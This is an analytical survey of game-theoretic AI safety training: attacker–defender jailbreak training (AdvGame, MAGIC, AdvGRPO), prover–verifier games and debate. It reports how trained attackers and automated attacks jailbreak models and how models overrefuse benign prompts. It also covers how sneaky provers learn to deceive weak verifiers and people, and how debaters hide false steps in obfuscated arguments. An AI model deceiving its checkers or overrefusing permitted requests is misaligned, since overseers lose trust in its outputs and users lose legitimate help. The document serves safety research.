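Paulus and colleagues' own system, AdvGame, first appeared in December 2025. Two similar systems followed. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced the system of the same name in February, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGRPO in June. All three systems train an attacker and a defender as separate language models. The attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, and the defender sees only that prompt. In AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker also rewrites benign requests, trying to make the defender refuse them.

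| | AdvGame | MAGIC | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's reward | Answering benign requests, deflecting harmful ones | ±1 for a safe or unsafe answer, ±0.5 for refusing only harmful requests | Low harm score on harmful requests, helpfulness on benign ones |
| Attacker's reward | Same criteria, with harmful and benign swapped | Minus the defender's reward, ±0.5 for correct format | Harm score, plus a score for the prompt itself |
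| Zero-sum | No | Yes, apart from the format reward | No |
| Updates | Both players at every step | One player at a time, switching every 15 steps | One player at a time, switching every 10 steps |
| Defenders | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Attacker at the start | Qwen2.5-7B, or Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed | Model fine-tuned on example attacks | Qwen2.5-7B or 14B, already trained against GPT-4.1 |

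AdvGame uses online DPO, and a judge model compares the outputs in pairs. The other two systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with the average reward of several outputs from the same prompt.

Wen and colleagues treat the attacker as the leader because it writes first in each exchange. After release, though, the developer leads. In a zero-sum game, the order would not matter if the defender could store a separate reply for every prompt. As in SLHF, its best reply to a prompt would then be the same however often the attacker sent it. Any fixed training set that contained every prompt would therefore produce the same defender. A trained attacker is useful because training covers only a small fraction of possible prompts, and a real network has to generalise to the rest.

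Ambiguous prompts are an exception even in theory. The defender should deflect such a prompt if most of the requests behind it are harmful and answer if most are benign, so its best reply depends on how the attacker behaves. To prove that their game has a unique equilibrium, Paulus and colleagues assume that the ideal defender knows the original request, which the trained defender has to infer.

### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

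Paulus and colleagues use "deflection" to mean giving safe, related information instead of a flat refusal. The simplest attacker to train against a defender with this goal would be one that receives the negative of the defender's reward. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. The made-up scores below illustrate the problem for a harmful request.

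| Defender's answer | Compliance score | Deflection score | Attacker's reward, sign reversed | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Safe, related information | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's reward is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, the attacker gains as much when the defender produces gibberish as when it produces harmful instructions. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A separate check stops the attacker from changing what the request means.

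A zero-sum game can also avoid this problem if its scores separate gibberish from harm. In MAGIC, the defender gets 1.5 for refusing a harmful request and −1.5 for a harmful answer. Gibberish would earn it 0.5 if the judge labelled it safe and not a refusal, so the attacker would still score more by drawing out a harmful answer. MAGIC is weaker on benign requests, where gibberish would earn the full 1.5 because the reward does not measure usefulness. This may help explain why the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 38.1 to 31.0 per cent, although the 7-billion-parameter model's rate barely changed.

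When the developer leads and the reward is not zero-sum, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies ignoring the attacker's reaction. The developer could in principle gain by committing to replies that steer the attacker, as the row player does by committing to Down. None of the three systems includes the response term that would account for this. AdvGame does, to a small extent, account for the defender's reaction to the attacker, by judging each attack on the better of the defender's two answers. Paulus and colleagues report that this produces a slightly better defender.

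### Safety and usefulness

All three systems made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on fixed sets of attacks. The table gives percentages before and after training, and the AdvGRPO results are for the larger attacker. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks shared online, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Test | AdvGame | MAGIC | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 18.8 → 4.7 |
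| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 85.9 → 21.2 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 → 10.3 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 39.3 → 24.0 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6 → 1.2 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 23.7 → 1.7 |
| Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 99.2 → 88.8 |
| Benign prompts answered, XSTest | 82.4 → 81.2 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 95.6 → 93.6 |
| MMLU | 71.8 → 71.8 | 73.3 → 73.5 | 73.5 → 73.3 |

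The columns do not rank the systems, because the three groups used different judges and got quite different scores for the same untrained model.

AdvGame worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. The share of benign WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent, and DAN attacks still succeeded 42 per cent of the time. Paulus and colleagues attribute the refusals to a weaker attacker, which wrote too narrow a range of benign prompts that look harmful. A version of AdvGame that used GRPO cut the success rate of DAN attacks on Llama to 0.3 per cent, but the model answered only 45.6 per cent of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, which is why attack success rates need to be reported with a measure of usefulness.

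### Fixed against trained attackers

AdvGame and MAGIC also each trained a defender against an attacker that did not adapt. Both attackers still wrote new prompts, so they were less limited than a fixed prompt set. AdvGame's fixed attacker had learned to format its output correctly but not to attack successfully. MAGIC used its attacker as it stood after fine-tuning on examples. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

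| Test | Untrained defender | Fixed attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame: attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| AdvGame: attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| AdvGame: attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| MAGIC: attack success, HarmBench | 36.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| MAGIC: attack success, WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 12.7 | 19.8 |
| MAGIC: attack success, DAN | 32.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
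| MAGIC: benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 91.6 | 96.8 |
| MAGIC: benign prompts answered, XSTest | 94.0 | 81.2 | 94.5 |
| MAGIC: AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 33.7 | 23.5 | 33.2 |

In AdvGame, the fixed attacker accounts for 82 to 99 per cent of the reduction in attack success, depending on the test. Training the attacker still halves the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak, without making the model less useful. Other design choices mattered more. For example, when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8 per cent.

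In MAGIC, the trained attacker mainly made the defender more useful. The defender trained against the fixed attacker was safer on two of the three sets, but it refused far more benign requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are similar. A trained attacker gets better at disguising benign requests as harmful ones, so the defender can't do well by refusing everything suspicious. When Wen and colleagues removed the attacker and trained on plain requests, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell to 2.9 per cent, but the defender answered only half of the benign WildJailbreak prompts.

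Both groups ran adaptive attacks on their final defenders, but neither reports the most important test, which is running such attacks on the defender trained against a fixed attacker. It is therefore unclear how much training against an adapting attacker helps against adapting attackers after release, and this benefit is the main argument for the extra computation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not include a frozen attacker in their ablations. They found that starting with an untrained attacker raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent, though results varied widely across three runs. A weak attacker rarely succeeds, so most of the defender's answers earn similar rewards and it has little to learn from.

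### What MAGIC's equilibrium result assumes

Wen and colleagues prove that the defender never gives an unsafe answer at a subgame perfect equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, the defender replies optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. They define an answer as safe if its reward is at least zero, and they assume that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal. An optimal defender gives only answers with the highest available reward, which is at least as high as the fallback's, so its answers are always safe.

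This argument does not depend on the attacker. The difficulty lies entirely in assuming that the defender replies optimally to every prompt, when training covers only the prompts the attacker writes. A language model also gives every text a nonzero probability, so it cannot rule out unsafe answers completely. Because the theorem defines safety by the reward, a harmful answer that the judge mistakenly rewards counts as safe, as does refusing a benign request, which earns 0.5.

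### Attackers stronger than the training partner

Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than the fixed sets suggest. Against AdvGame's Qwen defender, the automated attacks PAIR and TAP succeeded 7.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time, and GCG 25.3 per cent. GCG produces unreadable text, which Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of training. The KL penalty keeps their attacker close to ordinary language, so the attacker is a weakened follower in the same sense as a one-step image attack. The defence still helped, since the same three attacks succeeded against the untrained model 45 to 62 per cent of the time.

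HarmBench's prepared attacks succeeded against MAGIC's Qwen2.5-7B defender 5.5 per cent of the time, but the strongest automated attack that Wen and colleagues tried, AutoDAN-turbo, succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time, down from 75.0 per cent before training. They also tried ten multi-turn attack plans for each harmful request. At least one plan worked for 85.4 per cent of requests, down from 94.9 per cent before training.

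The attacker used in training is a poor substitute for such tests. MAGIC's trained attacker succeeded against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B 58 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for an untrained attacker. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded only 9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the untrained attacker. A developer who judged that defender using only the trained attacker would conclude that even a strong attacker had little chance against it.

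These systems trained attackers with at most 14 billion parameters, but real attackers can use larger models. In AdvGRPO, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one during training reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7 to 21.2 per cent, so training against stronger attackers may help further. The defender also answered fewer benign WildJailbreak prompts, 88.8 per cent instead of 95.6.

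### Cycling and narrow attacks

An attacker and defender that keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies. As the defender learns to resist the latest attacks, it may lose its resistance to older ones, which the attacker can then reuse. Reward curves alone do not show whether this is happening. In AdvGRPO, both players' rewards rose and fell before levelling off after about 500 steps, which could reflect cycling or real progress on both sides.

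A better test is to match defenders from each stage of training with attackers from every stage. Wen and colleagues did this with 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on, then found it increasingly hard to find attacks that worked, which they interpret as the game approaching an equilibrium. At most, the equilibrium is between these two models, since other attackers still succeeded often.

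AdvGame limits sudden swings by generating its training data with a moving average of each model's weights. Without the average, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent, a much larger loss of safety than freezing the attacker caused. Paulus and colleagues suggest that, without averaging, the models overfit to each other's most recent changes.

An attacker can also settle on one kind of attack. Suppose one kind works 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. An attacker trained only to succeed will drop the second, so the defender never learns to resist it. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this happen with GRPO: their attacker came to use the same kind of framing for almost every request. They suspect this explains why 24 per cent of DAN attacks still worked on their defender.

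Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies for the attacks' loss of diversity, both of which keep the attacker's choice of words less predictable. One raised a measure of the attacks' diversity in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered their success rate from 84 to 73 per cent. The other changed neither by much. Both remedies act on individual words, but the loss of diversity is in the overall strategy, so they propose rewarding the attacker for strategies it has not used before.

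### Red-teaming the evaluator

The judge can also be a weak point. MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard as its judge in training. Before that training, HarmBench's plain requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 25.6 per cent of the time when judged by GPT-4o and 24.1 per cent when judged by Qwen3Guard. After it, the rates were 13.4 and 1.9 per cent. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scale, and the test procedures differed in other ways. But the defender may also have learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard without becoming as safe as the 1.9 per cent rate implies, just as a policy can overoptimise a reward model.

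In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train language models to search for pairs of answers where people clearly prefer one and an evaluator prefers the other. People can then label the pairs they find, and developers can retrain the evaluator. Human preferences are unknown during the search, so it targets pairs on which five preference models trained on different prompts disagree.

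The leader writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the follower reads both and writes an alternative y′. Each preference model predicts the probability that y is better than y′. The follower tries to maximise the variance u of these five predictions and the leader tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum. With KL penalties of weight τ_F on the follower and τ_L on the leader, the equilibrium is unique and has a closed form:

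ω*(y′ | x, y) = ω_ref(y′ | x, y) exp(u(x, y, y′)/τ_F) / Z_F(x, y),

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(−V(x, y)/τ_L) / Z_L(x), with V(x, y) = τ_F log Z_F(x, y).

Here Z_F and Z_L are normalising sums, and V is the most the follower can achieve against y after subtracting its KL penalty. The follower's formula is the same as in SLHF, except that disagreement replaces preference.

Suppose the leader can give answer A or B, and the follower has two possible replies to each. The variance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.2 for both replies to A, and 0 and 0.4 for the replies to B. Against a frozen follower that picks replies at random, A and B are equally good. With both penalty weights at 0.1 and uniform reference policies, the equilibrium follower chooses the more divisive reply to B 98 per cent of the time. V is then 0.2 for A and 0.33 for B, so the leader gives A 79 per cent of the time.

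Formenti and colleagues prove that training both players at once, with the follower learning faster, converges to this equilibrium if the policies store separate probabilities. The proof does not cover the version for language models, where training was often unstable. Gradually raising the learning rates was not enough, so they also started both players at the same rate and gradually increased the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's.

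### The yield of real errors

The experiment used small language models and prompts from UltraFeedback, and another language model stood in for human judgement. Out of 1,600 comparisons from each pair of policies, Formenti and colleagues counted those that had high disagreement and also reversed the stand-in's preference. They defined high disagreement as a variance in the top tenth for the untrained policies.

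| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement and an error | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| High disagreement and an error on a clear preference | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All errors, whatever the disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the yield of errors that the disagreement test can flag, but it reduced the total number of errors. The yield is measured per comparison generated, although the scarce resource is usually human labels. Errors made up 29.7 per cent of the trained policies' flagged comparisons and roughly 44 per cent of the untrained policies' flagged comparisons, given that about a tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons were flagged. Even labelling the untrained policies' comparisons at random would have found more errors per label than labelling the trained policies' flagged ones, although some of the errors found at random would be near-ties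 that matter little. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors improves the evaluator.

They also trained a follower against a frozen leader. It was worse at following instructions than the one trained against a leader that kept learning, which suggests that an adapting leader discourages strange answers whose only merit is causing disagreement.

A more basic limit is that the five models can agree and be wrong. If all of them predict a 90 per cent chance that people prefer the worse answer, the variance is zero, so a search guided by variance would not be directed there. On held-out comparisons, the models' average prediction was wrong 40.6 per cent of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most, and 8 per cent of the time in the tenth where they disagreed least. The overall error rate was 24.3 per cent, so labelling the most disputed tenth would find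 only about a sixth of the errors. Mistakes that come from the labels are especially hard to find this way, because all five models learn from the same source.

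## Prover–verifier games: which player commits first

A model's answers are easier to evaluate if the model must support them with evidence. In a prover–verifier game, developers train a capable but untrusted prover to persuade a weaker verifier to accept its answers, while training the verifier to judge those answers correctly. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game and showed that the order of play determines whether it can work.

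### Completeness and soundness

Prover–verifier games come from interactive proofs in complexity theory. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the right answer is no. Suppose the question is whether there is a route through 500 cities shorter than some limit. Finding such a route is hard, but a verifier can easily check one that the prover sends. A verifier that accepts a route exactly when it visits every city and stays under the limit is complete and sound.

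Let v be the probability that the verifier gives to yes after reading the problem and the prover's message. The losses, averaged over problems, are:

| Right answer | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −log v | −log v |
| No | −log(1 − v) | −log v |

The players share an objective on yes problems and have opposed objectives on no problems, so the game as a whole is general-sum.

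### Eight orders of play

A player commits by fixing its strategy, which in practice means fixing its network's weights. Either the prover or the verifier can commit first, or both can commit at the same time. The players may learn the problem before, between or after these commitments, which makes eight possible orders.

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
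|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
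| Problem, both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after the problem is known. For a single known problem, the rule with the lowest loss is to always give that problem's correct answer, such as "yes", regardless of the proof. This rule would fail on problems with a different answer.

A verifier that commits before seeing the problem needs a rule that works for every problem. If the rule accepts any false proof, the prover will find and send it, and the verifier will incur a loss. The verifier also incurs a loss if the rule rejects every proof of some true claim. Only a complete and sound rule brings its loss to zero. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier can represent such a rule, so a verifier that leads will choose one. Conversely, any complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, because the verifier cannot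 improve on a loss of zero and the prover already convinces it wherever possible.

Simultaneous play keeps these good equilibria but adds bad ones. Suppose half the problems have the answer yes, and the verifier cannot solve any of them alone. If the prover always sends the same message and the verifier always gives yes a probability of 0.5, each has a loss of 0.69. Neither can lower its loss by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore a real proof and the prover's messages contain no information. If the verifier led, it could escape this equilibrium by committing to check routes, because the prover would then start sending them.

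### Why a prover that leads says nothing

If the prover commits first, the verifier learns how the prover's messages relate to the right answers and sets its probabilities accordingly. With balanced labels, an uninformative message leaves the verifier's probability of yes at 0.5, so the prover's loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, on every problem. Fully informative messages reduce the loss to zero on the yes problems, but on the no problems the verifier's probability of yes falls to zero and the prover's loss is unbounded.

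Partial information is also worse for the prover than none. If the messages leave the verifier's probability at 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, the prover's average loss is 0.92. The verifier's probabilities must always average 0.5, and because −log v is convex, spreading them out raises the average loss. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues named this outcome "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much material that nobody can tell what is true.

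The failure depends on the prover's loss. If the prover instead maximised the average probability of yes, it would get 0.5 whatever it revealed, so it would be indifferent. A prover can also lead usefully in a game with different payoffs, as in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

### A response term that does harm

Anil and colleagues also studied what gradient descent does in a small version of the game. The verifier must guess a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it sees only the prover's message. When the bit is 1, the prover can send a proof of this or a blank. When the bit is 0, it cannot forge that proof. Suppose it then always sends a blank, and let a be the share of 1s that it proves. The verifier's best response is to accept every proof and, when it sees a blank, to assign probability (1 − a)/(2 − a) to the bit being 1.

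| Share of 1s proved | Verifier's probability of yes after a blank | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 9% | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0% | Unbounded |

At a = 1/2, the direct term in the prover's gradient is −0.55. With the verifier's rule held fixed, sending more proofs lowers the prover's loss because the verifier is more likely to accept a proof than a blank. The response term is +1.00 because sending more proofs makes the verifier less likely to accept blanks, which the prover must still send for the 0s. The sum is +0.45, so a prover whose gradient includes the verifier's response sends fewer proofs.

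Anil and colleagues prove that, with slightly smoothed labels, training without the response term leads the prover to prove every case labeled 1, while training with the term leads to only blanks. The method therefore works because the term is left out, since the term helps whichever player has it and developers want to help the verifier.

The proof of the good outcome assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. Under Zrnic and colleagues' criterion, the slower learner is the natural leader, which here is the prover. The protocol still works only because the prover's gradient does not account for the advantage of leading.

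### Two toy tasks

The first experiment used the one-bit problem with 16 possible messages. In the second, each image contained a small red or blue plus sign, and the verifier had to identify its colour while looking at only part of the image. The prover could direct the verifier to a particular part.

Anil and colleagues tested whether the verifier had learned to check proofs by freezing it and then attacking it, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly. High training accuracy was not enough evidence, because the verifier might have learned some quirk of the prover's messages that goes with the right answer. Under attack, the verifier still accepted every problem whose correct answer was yes and wrongly accepted almost no others. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted everything. The image results come from the best of four runs, at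 the checkpoint that did best overall against optimised messages, so they are better evidence that training can find a sound protocol than that it does so reliably.

### Helpful and sneaky provers in school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used the game to make written solutions easier to check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They had found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimised ones.

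In this version, the verifier judges whether a proposed solution is correct. The prover receives one of two roles at random. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two steps:

1. A new verifier learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
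2. A new prover trained against that verifier until the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful role's correct ones.

Both models restarted from their initial weights every round, so only the stored solutions carried over.

To test whether people also found the solutions easier to judge, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. They had 15,983 judgements after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

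The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker. The wrong solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only a pilot with ten contractors used the sneaky prover's solutions, and the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, which suggests that the sneaky prover was learning to fool people, not just the verifier. It is still unclear whether people can reliably reject its solutions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, some by whether a weak verifier can catch bad answers and others by whether a person can follow the text.

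The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards and counted the steps each needed to find an exploit. After the first round, none found one within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three provers until round 4. Even smaller verifiers made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds.

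The choice of reward also affected the provers' writing styles. When the reward put correctness for the role ahead of convincing the verifier, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote differently, so a verifier could score well by recognising the style without finding any errors. With the reward used in the main experiment, a small classifier could barely tell the two roles apart by the last round.

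### The cost in correctness

Legibility training raised accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60 per cent with legibility training and 80 per cent with correctness training. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, but acknowledge that their estimate may be too pessimistic, because the same text had to be both the model's reasoning and its explanation.

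Kim and Lee first train a separate solver for correctness and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution, either faithfully, keeping its answer, or sneakily, arguing for a wrong one. They prove that at a verifier-leading equilibrium, the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here means only that the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions, so the solver may still get some problems wrong. They use Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier.

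| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator is almost guaranteed to keep the solver's accuracy, because its prompt includes the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. Kim and Lee did not test the more important question of whether people find the translation easier to check, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt that they would. In it, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the total as 168 without showing the addition, which the untrained translator had shown.

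The comparison may also overstate the tax. The ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the accuracy gain in this experiment, compared with half in OpenAI's. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may have done worse because it had no space to reason before writing its proof.

### Protocols that allow errors

The theorem about verifiers that commit first assumes that the verifier never accepts a false claim, but many useful proofs allow a small chance of error. Suppose a prover wants to show that two networks of points and lines differ in more than how their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

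In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) call a protocol valid if its worst error rates on yes problems and on no problems add up to less than 1. They argue that once errors are allowed, the original game's equilibria no longer match the valid protocols, even if the verifier leads. Their example of an invalid equilibrium is mistaken, because the prover has a better reply than the one they assign to it. A simpler example, without the prover's message, shows how the problem arises. Suppose the verifier can only randomize among three rules: accept A and B, accept A and C, or reject everything.

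| Problem | Right answer | Frequency | Accepted under an even mixture of the first two rules | Accepted under the mixture with the lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| B | No | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| C | No | 10% | 50% | 75% |

The even mixture is valid, with worst error rates of 0 and 50 per cent. The other mixture has less than half the even mixture's average loss because it gets the common problem B right. But it does so by treating the rare false claim C exactly like the true claim A, so its error rates add up to 100 per cent.

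Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the averages with worst cases. If c and s are the worst error rates on yes and no problems, the verifier minimises c + s and the prover minimises c − s. They also let the players exchange several messages. A protocol is then valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, in which each player comes within a set tolerance of its best loss. The tolerance is large, since the prover may be as much as 0.9 from its best loss when the best protocol's error rates add up to 0.1. Such an equilibrium guarantees only that the verifier is more likely to accept any true claim than any false one, though repeating the protocol can widen the gap.

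A second prover makes the verifier more powerful, because it can question them separately and compare their answers. The provers may agree on a plan and share random numbers beforehand, but they cannot communicate during questioning. Because the provers have the same loss, the analysis treats them as one player choosing a joint plan, which makes the solution a correlated equilibrium. The valid two-prover protocols are again the approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads.

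In an experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. The multi-message protocols with one and two provers outperformed a verifier trained alone by the largest margin, around 11 per cent. But the training method had lowered the accuracy of the verifier trained alone by reinforcing its early tendency to reject programs. A corrected method raised that verifier's accuracy substantially and changed the protocols' accuracy little, so part of their original advantage came from a weak baseline.

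### Does training in rounds give the verifier the lead?

None of these experiments computes the verifier's response term. Anil and colleagues thought it required too much computation, so they used alternating updates to look for a Nash equilibrium, then tested whether the verifier withstood attack. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method that includes the term and makes the prover learn faster than the verifier, but they did not train with it.

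In OpenAI's experiment, the prover acts as a follower because it trains against a verifier that has already been trained. The verifier, however, learns from earlier provers' solutions, a collection that grows each round but doesn't respond to the verifier as it trains. The verifier therefore learns to resist exploits that provers have already found, but not to anticipate how the next prover will react.

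Omitting the verifier's response term, which accounts for how the prover's messages change when the verifier changes, may lose less than it seems to. On any single problem, the two players want either the same thing or exact opposites. The verifier therefore doesn't need the term if it takes small steps and the prover can choose a unique best message for each problem separately.

Real training departs from these conditions. A network shares its weights across problems and roles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell late in each round. They also retrained the verifier fully instead of updating it in small steps, although keeping old solutions in the data should limit swings between rounds. If a verifier ignores the messages, the prover has no reason to prefer one message over another, so alternating training can get stuck in the coordination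 problem. Anil and colleagues reduced this risk by first training the prover to solve the task, so that its early messages would contain useful information.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) simplifies the follower further by replacing the trained sneaky player with noise added to the evidence. This saves computation, but the resulting errors are not optimised to deceive.

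A prover that kept learning across rounds, and whose reward counted later rounds, could gain by keeping the next verifier uninformed. Restarting the prover each round removes this incentive, because each of OpenAI's provers then trains against only one verifier.

A verifier written in advance necessarily commits first. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 100 tasks with fixed verifiers, including the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol passed 62 on average. Of the 40 tasks that required several rounds of messages, it failed eight despite finding the right method. But a fixed verifier requires a precise specification of what counts as a proof, which ordinary explanations in English lack.

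A person can also act as the verifier, but people make mistakes that theorems about ideal verifiers don't account for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If each check exposes a false claim half the time, the chance that a false claim passes seven checks is below 1 per cent. But if the person also wrongly rejects a good answer 5 per cent of the time, a true claim passes all seven checks only 70 per cent of the time.

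## Debate with a prover and an estimator

A person who cannot check a whole argument may still be able to settle one small dispute within it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models on this basis. Two models argue about the answer to a question, a judge with limited time or knowledge picks the winner, and each model is trained to win as often as it can. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, the writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which depends on the version of a software library. The judge then only has to look up the version.

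Each model optimises only its win rate, so the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly over a very long time.

By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves in a finite zero-sum game does not change either player's expected payoff as long as both can randomise. Suppose a debater hides one false step among 100, and its opponent can have one step checked. If the debater hides the step at random, the opponent has a 1 per cent chance of catching it, even if the opponent knows the odds. The chance is the same if the opponent picks a step at random, even if the debater knows that.

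But the theorem puts no limit on how much computation a strategy needs. A model with limited computation may be able to respond well to a particular opponent but have no single strategy that works against every opponent. Such a model does better as the follower, because it can analyze the leader's strategy before it responds.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Optimal play can require far more computation than any real debater has. For example, if a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, a fast test tells both debaters that it is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one. If it challenges a range at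 random, it has a 10 per cent chance of picking the right one, and that chance falls to one in a thousand if the debater splits each range into ten twice more.

This is an obfuscated argument, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They had already found remedies for simpler tricks. For example, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued, to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant. These remedies did not prevent obfuscation. A debater could build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing subclaims that sounded reasonable, supported the false answer and had about even odds of being true. The debater did not know which subclaims were false, so questioning could not reveal which ones were.

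As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could do this for every physics question they studied. They worked through examples but did not measure how often the judge reached a wrong verdict. The examples also show why a judge cannot simply distrust long arguments. Some honest arguments had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps are each 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are right is 74 per cent.

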